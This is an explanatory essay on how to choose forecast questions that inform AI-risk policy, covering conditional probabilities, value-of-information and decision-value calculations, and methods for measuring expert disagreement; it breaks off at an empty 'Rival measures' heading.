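# Choosing forecast questions that inform AI risk priorities and policy

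## Why the choice of forecast question matters

Judgmental forecasting uses human judgment to estimate the probability of future events, usually by pooling many people's estimates. Forecasters have long applied it to elections, wars and economic growth. Since the late 2010s they have also applied it to artificial intelligence, because governments, funders and AI companies want to know how fast the technology will advance and what harm it may do. Most forecasting research has studied how to make forecasts more accurate by finding people who predict well and combining their estimates. Much less has studied which events to forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), argue that policymakers may need forecasts on the right questions as much as they need accurate ones.

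Policy debates about AI already rest on forecasts that people rarely state. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people in hearings and workshops on AI tend to assume the risk is large enough to matter without stating the probability they have in mind. A published probability gives them something to disagree with. He compared forecasts of AI risk with forecasts of inflation, which professional forecasters in the United States have made in regular surveys since the 1960s. Unlike forecasts of AI catastrophe, though, inflation forecasts can soon be checked against the true figure.

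### Questions, scores and conditional probabilities

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms exact enough that someone can settle the answer on a stated date. Forecasters call this resolving the question. "Will AI transform the economy?" cannot be resolved, because people would disagree about what counts as transformed. Operationalization means turning a vague question like this into an exact one, such as "Will the World Bank report world economic growth above 15 percent for any year before 2045?" Some questions ask for a yes or no, and the forecaster answers with a probability. Others ask for a number or a date, and the forecaster spreads her probability over a range of values.

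We can learn little about a forecaster from one resolved question. If she gave an event a 20 percent chance and it happened, that alone doesn't make her forecast wrong. Over many questions, she is well calibrated if about one in five of the events she rates at 20 percent happen, about half of those she rates at 50 percent, and so on. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of the questions on a list resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 20 percent to every one is perfectly calibrated.

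The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so the same forecaster would score 0.5.

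Superforecasters are generalists who have proved unusually accurate on short-term questions in many fields. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed the project's lessons about accuracy in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Nobody, superforecaster or expert, has a comparable record on questions that take decades to resolve.

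A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Take an invented case. A forecaster cares about a disaster caused by AI before 2050; call it U. She also has in mind a nearer event, C: by 2030, an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a national power grid for a day. She gives C a 20 percent chance. If C happens she would put U at 15 percent, written P(U|C) = 0.15, and if C does not happen she would put it at 2.5 percent. Her overall probability of U has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each branch is:

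P(U) = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.05

She puts the probability of the disaster (U) at 5 percent today. In 2030 she will raise it to 15 percent if the attack (C) has happened or lower it to 2.5 percent if it has not. The attack would triple her current probability of disaster, and that ratio, P(U|C) divided by P(U), is the relative risk. The attack need not cause the disaster, since it may only be a symptom of whatever does. Her forecast on C can also be scored in 2030, at 0.64 if the attack happened and 0.04 if it did not. Her forecast on U can't be scored until the disaster strikes or 2050 arrives.

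### Relevance against resolvability

The central difficulty is that the outcomes that matter most in debates about AI risk lie far off. FRI calls a question about such an outcome the ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues used the question of whether the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. This question is exact enough to resolve, but it provides no useful feedback, because governments can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, and if the answer were yes, few people would be left to learn from it.

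Debate has not resolved forecasters' disagreement about extinction risk. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. Karger cautioned that researchers do not know how to reliably elicit probabilities this low. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. Neither group can appeal to its forecasting method to settle the question either. Accuracy declines once questions reach several years ahead, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, and an unprecedented event may have no base rate (a record of how often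 similar things have happened).

Questions that resolve soon can have little relevance to AI risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give the example of whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, which will be beyond dispute within hours of the last game but is useless as the first step in a chain of forecasts about AI. They call the wider problem the trade-off between rigor and relevance, and concede that it underlies the criticism that early forecasting tournaments were games of trivial pursuit. They recommend a portfolio that includes some questions that resolve cleanly but whose relevance to the outcome is doubtful, and others that are clearly relevant but resolve late or never.

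For questions that won't resolve for decades, Karger and colleagues propose a substitute score. Two teams of proven forecasters answer the same question separately, and each also predicts the other team's median answer. This provides feedback within days, but only about other people's opinions, and they acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

The other proposed bridge is the indicator, a nearer, observable event or measurement whose result should change the probability of the ultimate question. For someone worried that climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100, McCaslin and colleagues suggest the average global temperature in 2040, which would reduce the uncertainty without settling the question. Economists face the same problem when they evaluate a school program by its effect on adult earnings. They cannot wait ten years for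 the earnings, so they look for short-term measures that predict them. Susan Athey gave this example at a 2019 Stanford workshop on measuring AI, summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). She also warned that improving the short-term measure can work directly against the long-term outcome, which is a risk in AI too.

Karger described one direct trial of how much near-term indicators can change views on AI risk, and the result was discouraging. FRI brought together people who put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 25 percent and people who put it at 0.1 percent, and asked how their estimates would change depending on whether various events happened by 2030. The best single question closed the gap by about 1 percentage point in expectation. The trial measured disagreement among only 22 people, and an indicator that moves both groups in the same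 direction can still be worth watching. But the result shows that a near-term question can look sensible without being useful for this purpose.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, people choose indicators by informed hunch. In 2015, experts nominated three early-warning signs for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040. The researchers had asked for signs that correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other, but no objective method guaranteed that the experts had chosen well from the enormous number of possible signs.

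### How forecasters have chosen AI questions

By default, popularity determines which questions get forecast, because people on an open platform write questions and others answer the ones they like. These questions tend to be interesting in themselves, but nobody selects them for what they reveal about some further outcome. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted AI questions from existing platforms by topic, nearly half concerned the acceleration of AI. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, made up 12 percent, and concrete harms from AI made up 7 percent. Among questions that grew out of FRI's interviews, mostly with people who worry about AI risk, alignment and concrete harms made up 20 percent each. Those interviewees aren't a neutral standard, but the comparison shows how much a crowd's interests can differ from the concerns of people who work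 on the problem.

Questions about AI vary widely even on a single forecasting platform. In June 2026 Metaculus, one of the largest, listed one question on the top score any model would reach on a capability index by the end of August, with 109 forecasters, and another on how many leading AI companies would mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034, with 18 forecasters. By July 2026 Metaculus was grouping questions into indexes around larger themes. One index had eight questions on whether the world would be ready for human-level AI in 2030. Grouping makes the theme explicit, but someone still has to choose the questions in each index.

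The next step up is to ask experts to comment on a draft list. The organizers of the XPT did this fairly informally with specialists. McCaslin and colleagues, who include all five people who wrote the 2025 paper on that tournament, judged that this improved the list but did not identify its most informative questions.

An earlier and more deliberate attempt was a tournament held between December 2018 and December 2019 by Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks data on AI. The organizers used structured interviews to write 100 questions that they expected to be valuable to policymakers. Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented the results at the Stanford workshop. Mishra and colleagues report 2,700 predictions, an average of 27 per question, and a Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by then. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score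 0.25. The score is an early one that covers only the questions that resolved fastest. More importantly, it measures accuracy, and the summary gives no comparable figure for whether the questions were valuable to policymakers, which was the reason for the interviews.

A second set of questions from the same period shows why the distinction matters. In 2019 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) reviewed them. About 70 percent of the pooled forecasts beat a guess spread evenly over the possible range. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number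 of papers. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate at around two years than at under one, but 69 questions are too few to rule out a decline.

Prieto also asked whether some of the forecast questions had anything to do with AI progress. One group was about a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. As far as he could tell, most of these run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines lacked the graphics chips on which AI training depends. Another group asked for the number of new papers in a subfield over roughly six months, which may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. These questions resolved without trouble, but the funder might have learned very little even from perfect forecasts of them.

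Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, had already listed six properties that a forecasting target should have. Among other things, a target should indicate an achievement that matters, such as a capability that threatens many jobs. Its wording should be clear enough that no judge later has to ask what it meant. It should be likely enough in the near term that people learn something whether or not it happens. People who forecast it well should also tend to forecast distant events well, and the targets in a set should overlap as little as possible.

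The remaining property is accuracy as an indicator, which Dafoe described in terms of conditional probability. The target should almost certainly have come true if the important event is at hand, and almost certainly have stayed false if it is not. The hypothetical cyberattack above is mediocre by that standard, because the figures in that example imply that the attack happens in 60 percent of the futures with a disaster and does not happen in 82 percent of the futures without one.

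For a rare catastrophe, two of these demands conflict. A target that almost never comes true unless disaster is close must be nearly as rare as the disaster, so its near-term probability will be tiny. This is another form of the conflict between relevance and resolvability. Dafoe's hope that skill at near-term forecasting indicates skill at long-term forecasting is also hard to check before the long-term questions resolve.

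Two years later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) put the problem at the top of a research agenda. The agenda came from a Delphi study, in which participants answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's replies, and then rate the ideas in it. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part. The agenda has ten clusters of open questions, ordered roughly by how often participants had raised them, and it opens with "What are the most important forecasting targets". Participants also rated methods from 1 to 5. Identifying clear and effective targets averaged 4.29 for importance, second only to methods that combine statistics with judgment, but its feasibility score of 3.67 was below the average for all methods.

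Seven people gave that importance rating, so the decimals deserve little weight. Most of the 15 also belonged to the community around the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, according to the post there that introduced *Forecasting AI Progress*. The agenda's most useful observation, which does not depend on the scores, is that experts may be good at producing targets that resolve, but those targets may still be of no practical use to decision makers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested asking decision makers directly which past questions would have helped them.

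### The order of the work

In the forecasting cycle that McCaslin and colleagues describe, researchers settle the scope, generate questions and collect forecasts, and they ask policymakers whether the results are useful only near the end of each round. Starting with the policymaker is safer, because a question can be precise and informative but have no bearing on anything that anyone can change. Researchers then begin with a decision that somebody has to make and choose a measure of how informative an answer would be. FRI uses the value of information, which is the expected change in belief. Researchers can then look for candidate questions among experts and among people who disagree, and word them so that they resolve without dispute. They can link several indicators to the ultimate question, for instance in a conditional tree, a simple network of probabilities running from near events to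 the distant one, and ask how a given policy would change the forecasts. After that, they have to test whether the chosen questions informed anyone. Finally, the people who will act on the answers agree in advance on what they will do in response to each one.

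## Starting from the decision

Decision analysis is a way to work through a hard choice by writing down the options, the possible results and their probabilities. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, say that in practice most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results rather than computation. For someone choosing forecast questions, finding the right problem means settling who decides, what that person can do, when they must choose and how bad each result would be for them. These facts determine how probable a harm must be before a different option becomes the best one.

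### From options to a threshold

In an invented example, a government agency must decide by the end of the year whether to pay for a safeguard against one kind of AI accident. The safeguard costs 10 (in millions of dollars, say). The accident would cost 1,000, and the safeguard would prevent 80 percent of that loss. The agency puts the probability of the accident at 0.5 percent.

To compare the options, the agency multiplies each loss by its probability. Without the safeguard, its expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. With the safeguard, it pays 10 for certain and still bears a fifth of the accident risk, so its expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11. On these figures, the agency should not buy the safeguard.

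If the probability of the accident is p, the safeguard saves 0.8 × 1,000 × p, or 800p. It is worth its price only when 800p is more than 10, so the agency's action threshold is a probability of 1.25 percent. For any safeguard of this kind, the threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent if the accident happened.

A threshold also limits how much precaution a common argument about AI can justify. Many people hold that society should prepare early for advanced AI, because being caught unprepared would cost far more than preparing too soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) present this argument and the worry that it can justify almost any spending on precaution. (RAND, the US policy research organization that published their work, discloses that language models drafted most of the text under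 the direction of human researchers.) In the invented case, the accident costs a hundred times as much as the safeguard, but the safeguard still isn't worth buying at a probability of 0.5 percent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also warn that some costs of precaution are diffuse and slow to appear, such as research that nobody pursues because of a rule. An agency that leaves those costs out will set its threshold too low.

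Sometimes this exercise shows that no forecast is necessary. If one option is best at every probability that anyone seriously defends, learning more about the probability can't change the choice. Sarma and colleagues think that support for AI research and training should continue whatever people believe about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of AGI's arrival wouldn't help with that decision. It could help a lot with a decision about strict near-term safety requirements, which they think make sense only if AGI is close.

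### What an answer is worth

Statisticians worked out how to price information by asking when a sample is worth its cost. In the early 1960s, Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to that question. Ronald Howard put the same idea simply in a 1966 paper, reprinted by Howard and Matheson. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one unknown quantity before you choose. The most you should pay for the answer is the difference between what you expect to gain with it and what you expect to gain without it.

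Howard worked with profits. In terms of losses, the decision value of a question is the expected loss under the best choice now, minus the expected loss when the decision-maker learns the answer first:

decision value = min E[loss] − Σ P(answer) × min E[loss | answer]

Here "min" means the loss under the best option, and the sum is over all possible answers. Decision analysts usually call this quantity the value of information, but FRI uses that name for the expected change in belief.

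The agency is considering two forecast questions that resolve before its deadline. Question A might be whether a smaller accident of the same kind will happen by October. The agency thinks a yes is 10 percent likely and would raise its estimate of the large accident's risk from 0.5 to 2 percent. Because the estimates after a yes and a no, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.5 percent, a no would lower the estimate to 0.33 percent. After a yes, the agency expects to lose 20 without the safeguard and 14 with it, so it buys the safeguard and cuts its expected loss by 6. After a no, it declines the safeguard, as it would have without asking the question. The question therefore has a decision value of 0.10 × 6 = 0.6.

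Question B might be whether the number of companies using the risky type of system will double by October. A yes is 40 percent likely and would raise the risk to 1.2 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.03 percent. Neither figure is above 1.25 percent, so the agency will decline the safeguard either way.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 10% | 40% |
| Risk after a yes | 2% | 1.2% |
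| Risk after a no | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| Expected change in belief | 0.0023 bits | 0.0053 bits |
| Agency buys the safeguard | after a yes | never |
| Decision value | 0.6 | 0 |

In bits, the unit for the expected change in belief, B is more than twice as informative as A, but it is useless to the agency. Howard warned about this kind of mismatch. He wrote that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, a measure based only on probabilities assigns the same information to both.

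Bits are the right measure for one decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a person's only task is to state a probability, and she is scored with a logarithmic penalty for being wrong, then the decision value of a signal equals the expected change in her belief. A forecaster in a tournament is in roughly this position. Bits are also a reasonable default when many people will use a forecast and nobody knows their thresholds. They are a poor guide for an agency deciding whether to buy one safeguard at a known price.

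The same method gives an upper limit on the value of any research into the accident. Suppose the clairvoyant could tell the agency whether the accident will happen if the agency does nothing. In the 0.5 percent of cases when it would happen, the agency would buy the safeguard and cut its loss from 1,000 to 210, saving 790. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.005 × 790 = 3.95 to this agency, and no forecasting project about the accident can be worth more. A project that answers only question A should cost less than 0.6.

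Howard's example shows that an answer's value can be far out of proportion to the uncertainty it removes. A company is bidding for a contract. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96, and learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win the contract. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two.

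That last result matters for question B, which is worth zero only if the agency asks it alone. Suppose the agency can also ask a second question with the same probabilities as B, and the two answers are independent given whether the accident happens. Both answers will be yes about 16 percent of the time, and the risk will then be about 2.9 percent, well above the threshold. Together the two questions are worth about 2.1, more than three times the value of A. Amin and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor an AI system's is enough to justify treatment, but the two combined may be.

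Adding an option can also make B useful. Suppose the agency could buy a cheaper safeguard that costs 2 and prevents 30 percent of the loss. This safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.67 percent, so after a yes on B the agency would buy it and save a net 1.6. B now has a decision value of 0.64, against 0.6 for A, although no forecast has changed. Before dismissing a question because it can't change the choice, an analyst should check whether the list of options omits a modest one.

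A late answer, by contrast, can make a question less valuable. If the answer to A arrives when half of the dangerous period has passed, even a yes leaves only about a 1 percent risk ahead. The safeguard is then no longer worth buying at full price, so A's decision value falls to zero.

In theory, decision value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore an answer, but people don't always use answers well. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, and so counts the shared part twice. In their model, an informative signal can then make decisions worse. An agency could make this mistake if it read two forecasts drawing on the same news as separate confirmations, and could then buy a safeguard it doesn't need.

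### The same questions for different people

Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk. For the same reasons, they should ask different forecast questions. Questions A and B show how different these can be.

A grant-maker ranking risks has usually settled how much it will spend and is deciding where. Suppose a foundation will spend 10 either on the agency's safeguard or on another project that is known to reduce expected losses by 5. At today's 0.5 percent risk, the safeguard would reduce them by 4, so the other project is better. The safeguard becomes the better choice once the risk is above 0.625 percent, because the cost is the same either way. Both questions can now change the choice. A is worth 1.1 to the foundation and B is worth 1.84,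 so B is the better question for the grant-maker, although it was useless to the agency. A question whose answer would double the value of both projects is worth nothing here, because the ranking would stay the same. General questions about the speed of AI progress may often be unhelpful for this reason to a grant-maker comparing AI risks with one another.

A laboratory deciding whether to release a model has a much shorter deadline and needs evidence about that model. It might ask whether outside testers, given two weeks, can get the model to carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so the laboratory needs this evidence before release. The laboratory's losses from an accident may also differ from everyone else's. If it would bear only a tenth of the total, its threshold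 for paying for the safeguard itself rises to 12.5 percent, and neither A nor B could change its decision. Better forecasts won't help much then, but a rule that makes the laboratory bear more of the losses might.

The delay is long for a legislator because a rule takes time to draft, pass and enforce. Sarma and colleagues give the example of job losses from AI. Expanding unemployment insurance and retraining programs takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts when the losses appear would have the programs in place only years later. The legislator therefore needs questions that resolve years before the harm would peak and that cover conditions that will still matter when the rule takes effect.

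The legislator's best question may be about the cost of the safeguard rather than the harm. Suppose the safeguard is a legal requirement whose cost to society is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The average is still 10, so at a 0.5 percent risk the legislator should vote against it. But if the cost is 2, the requirement is worth passing even at today's risk, because it prevents an expected loss of 4 and so saves a net 2. Learning the cost is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, more than the 0.6 that question A is worth at the average cost. People who worry about AI risk tend to write questions about AI risk, but a legislator with these figures should first commission a study of compliance costs.

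Daniel Owen's chapter in Howard and Matheson's collection describes an interview method that makes this oversight less likely. The analyst starts from the result the decision-maker cares about, such as cash flow, and asks what she would most like to know to reduce her uncertainty about it. If she says revenue, the analyst asks what else she would want to know once she had that figure, and then works backward from each answer. The diagram omits quantities she already knows well. The method would quickly bring up the safeguard's cost and effectiveness as well as the probability of the accident.

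### When nobody trusts the probability

All these calculations start from a figure such as 0.5 percent, and nobody has good grounds for one when the harm is unprecedented. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks this is a reason to ask for more than a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. He argues that probability handles randomness well, but that ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe.

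His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, so your Belief, in the technical sense, is 1/6. Only two sides definitely lack a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, and the difference between them measures ignorance.

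Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. A 25 percent probability could therefore come from an expert with no ignorance, at [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who knows almost nothing, at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and a policymaker would want to know which.

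Lohn applies this to the two groups in FRI's trial who put the risk of extinction from AI at 25 percent and 0.1 percent. He notes that it is mathematically possible for both to have a Belief of 0.0005 and to disagree only about the case against extinction and how much they don't know. He recognizes that the groups' stated reasons make this unlikely. The worried group cited precedents of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the skeptics held that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so they probably also disagree about the evidence for extinction. But nobody asked them the questions that would distinguish between these possibilities.

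The method's results can vary widely when an analyst combines experts' views. Lohn gives the example of two hypothetical experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they assign it to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 0.03 or 0.04, depending on which of two popular rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and he doesn't claim that Belief and Plausibility will be more accurate than probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence for the harm is and how strong the evidence against it is.

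But the agency still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it wants to minimize its expected loss, buying means that it treats the risk as at least 1.25 percent, and declining means that it treats the risk as no higher than that, even if nobody states a number. Lohn gives no rule for turning his three numbers into a choice. Suppose an expert's view of the accident is [0.001, 0.199, 0.8]. Lohn's conversion gives a probability of 0.5 percent, so the agency should decline. If the agency instead splits the ignorance equally between accident and no accident, which is just as easy to defend, it gets 40 percent and should buy. The Plausibility of the accident is 80 percent, but almost any unstudied harm has high Plausibility, so an agency that compared Plausibility with its threshold would buy nearly every safeguard.

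A range of probabilities is a simpler way to express ignorance, and it makes the disagreement easier to test. Suppose the agency will say only that the risk is between 0.1 and 2.1 percent. Its expected loss is then between 1 and 21 if it declines the safeguard, and between 10.2 and 14.2 if it buys. Decision rules that don't require a single probability from the range lead to different choices. An agency that wants to limit its worst expected loss should buy, because 14.2 is less than 21. An agency that wants to limit its regret, meaning how much its expected loss exceeds that of the better option, should decline, because its regret could reach 9.2 if it buys but only 6.8 if it doesn't.

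The implied threshold still applies to an agency that buys to minimize its expected loss. The agency must put at least 57.5 percent of the weight on the top of the range, or the average falls below 1.25 percent. So the reply to Lohn holds for anyone who compares expected losses. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can reject it, but then the advice depends entirely on where somebody set the upper end of the range.

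The agency can use the range to judge whether it needs more information, which it could not do from 0.5 percent alone. If the range ran from 0.1 to 1 percent, the agency could decline the safeguard without further research, because the safeguard would lose money at every point in the range. Because the range includes 1.25 percent, the agency's uncertainty affects the choice, and it may be worth paying to reduce that uncertainty.

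How much the agency should pay for a study depends on the spread of estimates the study might produce. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 0.5 percent. One has studied the accident so thoroughly that no further research would change her estimate. The other thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a good study would put the risk at 0.1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it would put it at 2.1 percent, which also averages 0.5. Both should advise the agency to decline the safeguard today. But the study is worth nothing on the first forecaster's view and 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36 on the second's, more than twice as much as question A. Lohn's two extra questions would help the agency tell these forecasters apart. To price the study, the agency would also have to ask each forecaster how much the possible results would change her estimate and how likely each result is.

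## Measuring how informative a question is

FRI measures how informative a question is by its value of information (VOI), which depends only on how likely each answer is and how far that answer would move a forecaster's estimate. VOI does not account for costs or options.

### From entropy to the value of information

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability x, the entropy in bits is

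H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

A forecaster who gives an event a 50 percent chance has 1 bit of uncertainty, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. At 5 percent she has 0.286 bits. At 0.1 percent she is already nearly certain the event won't happen, so she has only 0.0114 bits left to reduce.

Let p be her current probability of the ultimate question U, and q her probability that the crux resolves yes. After a yes she would move to p₁, and after a no to p₀. The value of information is her entropy now, minus the entropy she expects to have once she knows the answer:

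VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

In the earlier example of an AI disaster and an attack on a power grid, p is 5 percent, q is 20 percent, p₁ is 15 percent and p₀ is 2.5 percent. The forecaster's entropy is 0.286 bits now. It would be 0.610 after a yes and 0.169 after a no, for a weighted average of 0.257. The answer to the question about the attack would therefore reduce the forecaster's entropy by 0.0295 bits on average.

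A yes would more than double her entropy, because 15 percent is closer to an even chance than 5 percent is. She would have learned a lot and become less sure. We can measure what she learned on each branch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the new belief is from the old one:

KL(p₁‖p) = p₁ log₂(p₁/p) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁)/(1 − p))

Suppose she earns a score equal to the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. The divergence is the improvement she expects from switching to the new probability, if the new one is right. It is never negative. In this example it is 0.101 bits after a yes and 0.0115 after a no, and the average over both answers is the figure we had before:

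0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.0115 = 0.0295

The two calculations agree if the forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Each logarithm of a ratio splits into a difference, so log₂(p₁/p) becomes log₂ p₁ − log₂ p. The terms that contain only updated beliefs then add up to −qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀). The remaining terms are −log₂ p times the average updated belief, and −log₂(1 − p) times one minus that average. Consistency requires the average updated belief to equal p, so these terms add up to H(p).

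The divergence and the fall in entropy agree only when averaged over both answers. A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues equates the two after a yes alone, which isn't correct in general. In the grid example, the divergence after a yes is 0.101 bits, while entropy rises by 0.323 bits.

VOI is also the mutual information between the crux and the ultimate question. Mutual information compares the probability that two events both happen with what it would be if they were independent. Here those probabilities are qp₁ and qp, so their ratio is p₁/p, and the sum is the same as before. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to score questions that language models write.

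### Percentage of maximum, and the coherence rule

The most informative crux possible would settle U completely, reducing entropy to zero, so its VOI would be H(p). Dividing a crux's VOI by H(p) gives the percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI), the share of her uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove. For the grid attack question, this is 0.0295/0.286, or 10 percent.

FRI prefers this percentage because raw VOI gives low scores to anyone who starts out nearly certain. But the percentage can make a small amount of information look large. Learning 0.0029 bits removes a quarter of the uncertainty of a forecaster who starts at 0.1 percent, but less than half a percent of the uncertainty of one who starts at 17 percent.

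Someone nearly certain also can't expect to change her mind much, because her forecasts must obey a coherence rule:

P(U) ≥ P(U|C) × P(C)

The probability that the crux and the ultimate event both happen can't be greater than the probability that the ultimate event happens. So a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1 percent can't believe there is more than a 1 percent chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 10 percent. Relative risk also can't be greater than 1/P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the crux. If a crux is 50 percent likely, the crux happening can at most double the risk.

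FRI's survey software checked each set of answers against this rule and asked respondents to revise any that broke it. One superforecaster's answers passed the check and produced a remarkable score. The crux was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely or using their money, among other restrictions. This respondent put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1 percent and the crux at 0.5 percent, but said that a yes would raise the risk of extinction to 10 percent. From these figures,

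p₀ = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995 = 0.0005

VOI = 0.0114 − 0.005 × 0.469 − 0.995 × 0.00623 = 0.0029 bits

This is 25 percent of the maximum. The answers imply that the crux would come true in half of the futures in which AI causes extinction, but in only one in 200 futures overall.

An invented crux provides a comparison. The forecaster again starts at 0.1 percent, and she thinks the crux is 39 percent likely, with a relative risk of 1.9. A yes would raise her estimate to 0.19 percent, and a no would lower it to 0.04 percent. The VOI is 0.00037 bits, or about 3 percent of the maximum. This crux is judged 78 times as likely as the superforecaster's, but its VOI is only about an eighth as large, because the superforecaster's crux would cause a hundredfold update, which more than makes up for its low probability.

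Incoherent answers don't have to go back for revision. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an imaginary expert puts U at 10 percent, thinks about a related event, and finds that her conditional forecasts imply 13 percent. The post treats this inconsistency as a sign that the related event is informative, since thinking about it changed her mind. (Its sample code labels the results as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so the figures are about 3.3 times too small.)

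That may be a good way to learn what an expert thinks, but it mixes the value of knowing the answer with the value of having considered the question. Suppose she first puts U at 10 percent, then says she would put it at 13 percent whether the crux resolved yes or no. Knowing the answer would be useless to her, yet the expected divergence from her original estimate is 0.007 bits, and the entropy formula gives −0.088 bits. It is safer to replace her first estimate with the 13 percent that her conditional estimates imply before calculating. Both formulas then give zero.

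### Measuring disagreement

VOI describes one person's uncertainty, so for two people who disagree, FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD). VOD is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the crux's answer. FRI measures disagreement using KL divergence in both directions, based on what each person would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

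Suppose a worried forecaster puts U at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 2 percent. The worried forecaster thinks a crux is 50 percent likely and would move U to 30 percent after a yes or 10 percent after a no. The skeptic thinks the crux is 10 percent likely and would move U to 11 percent or 1 percent. FRI weights the two answers using a single probability for the crux, which it gets from the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the mean is 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The crux would remove about half of their disagreement.

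After a yes, the two would be at 30 and 11 percent, a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with 18 now, when they are at 20 and 2 percent. By FRI's measure, their disagreement would still fall, because 30 and 11 are much closer in ratio than 20 and 2. Readers interested in the gap in percentage points would need to calculate it separately. VOD can also be negative, when the pair expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

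### Rival measures

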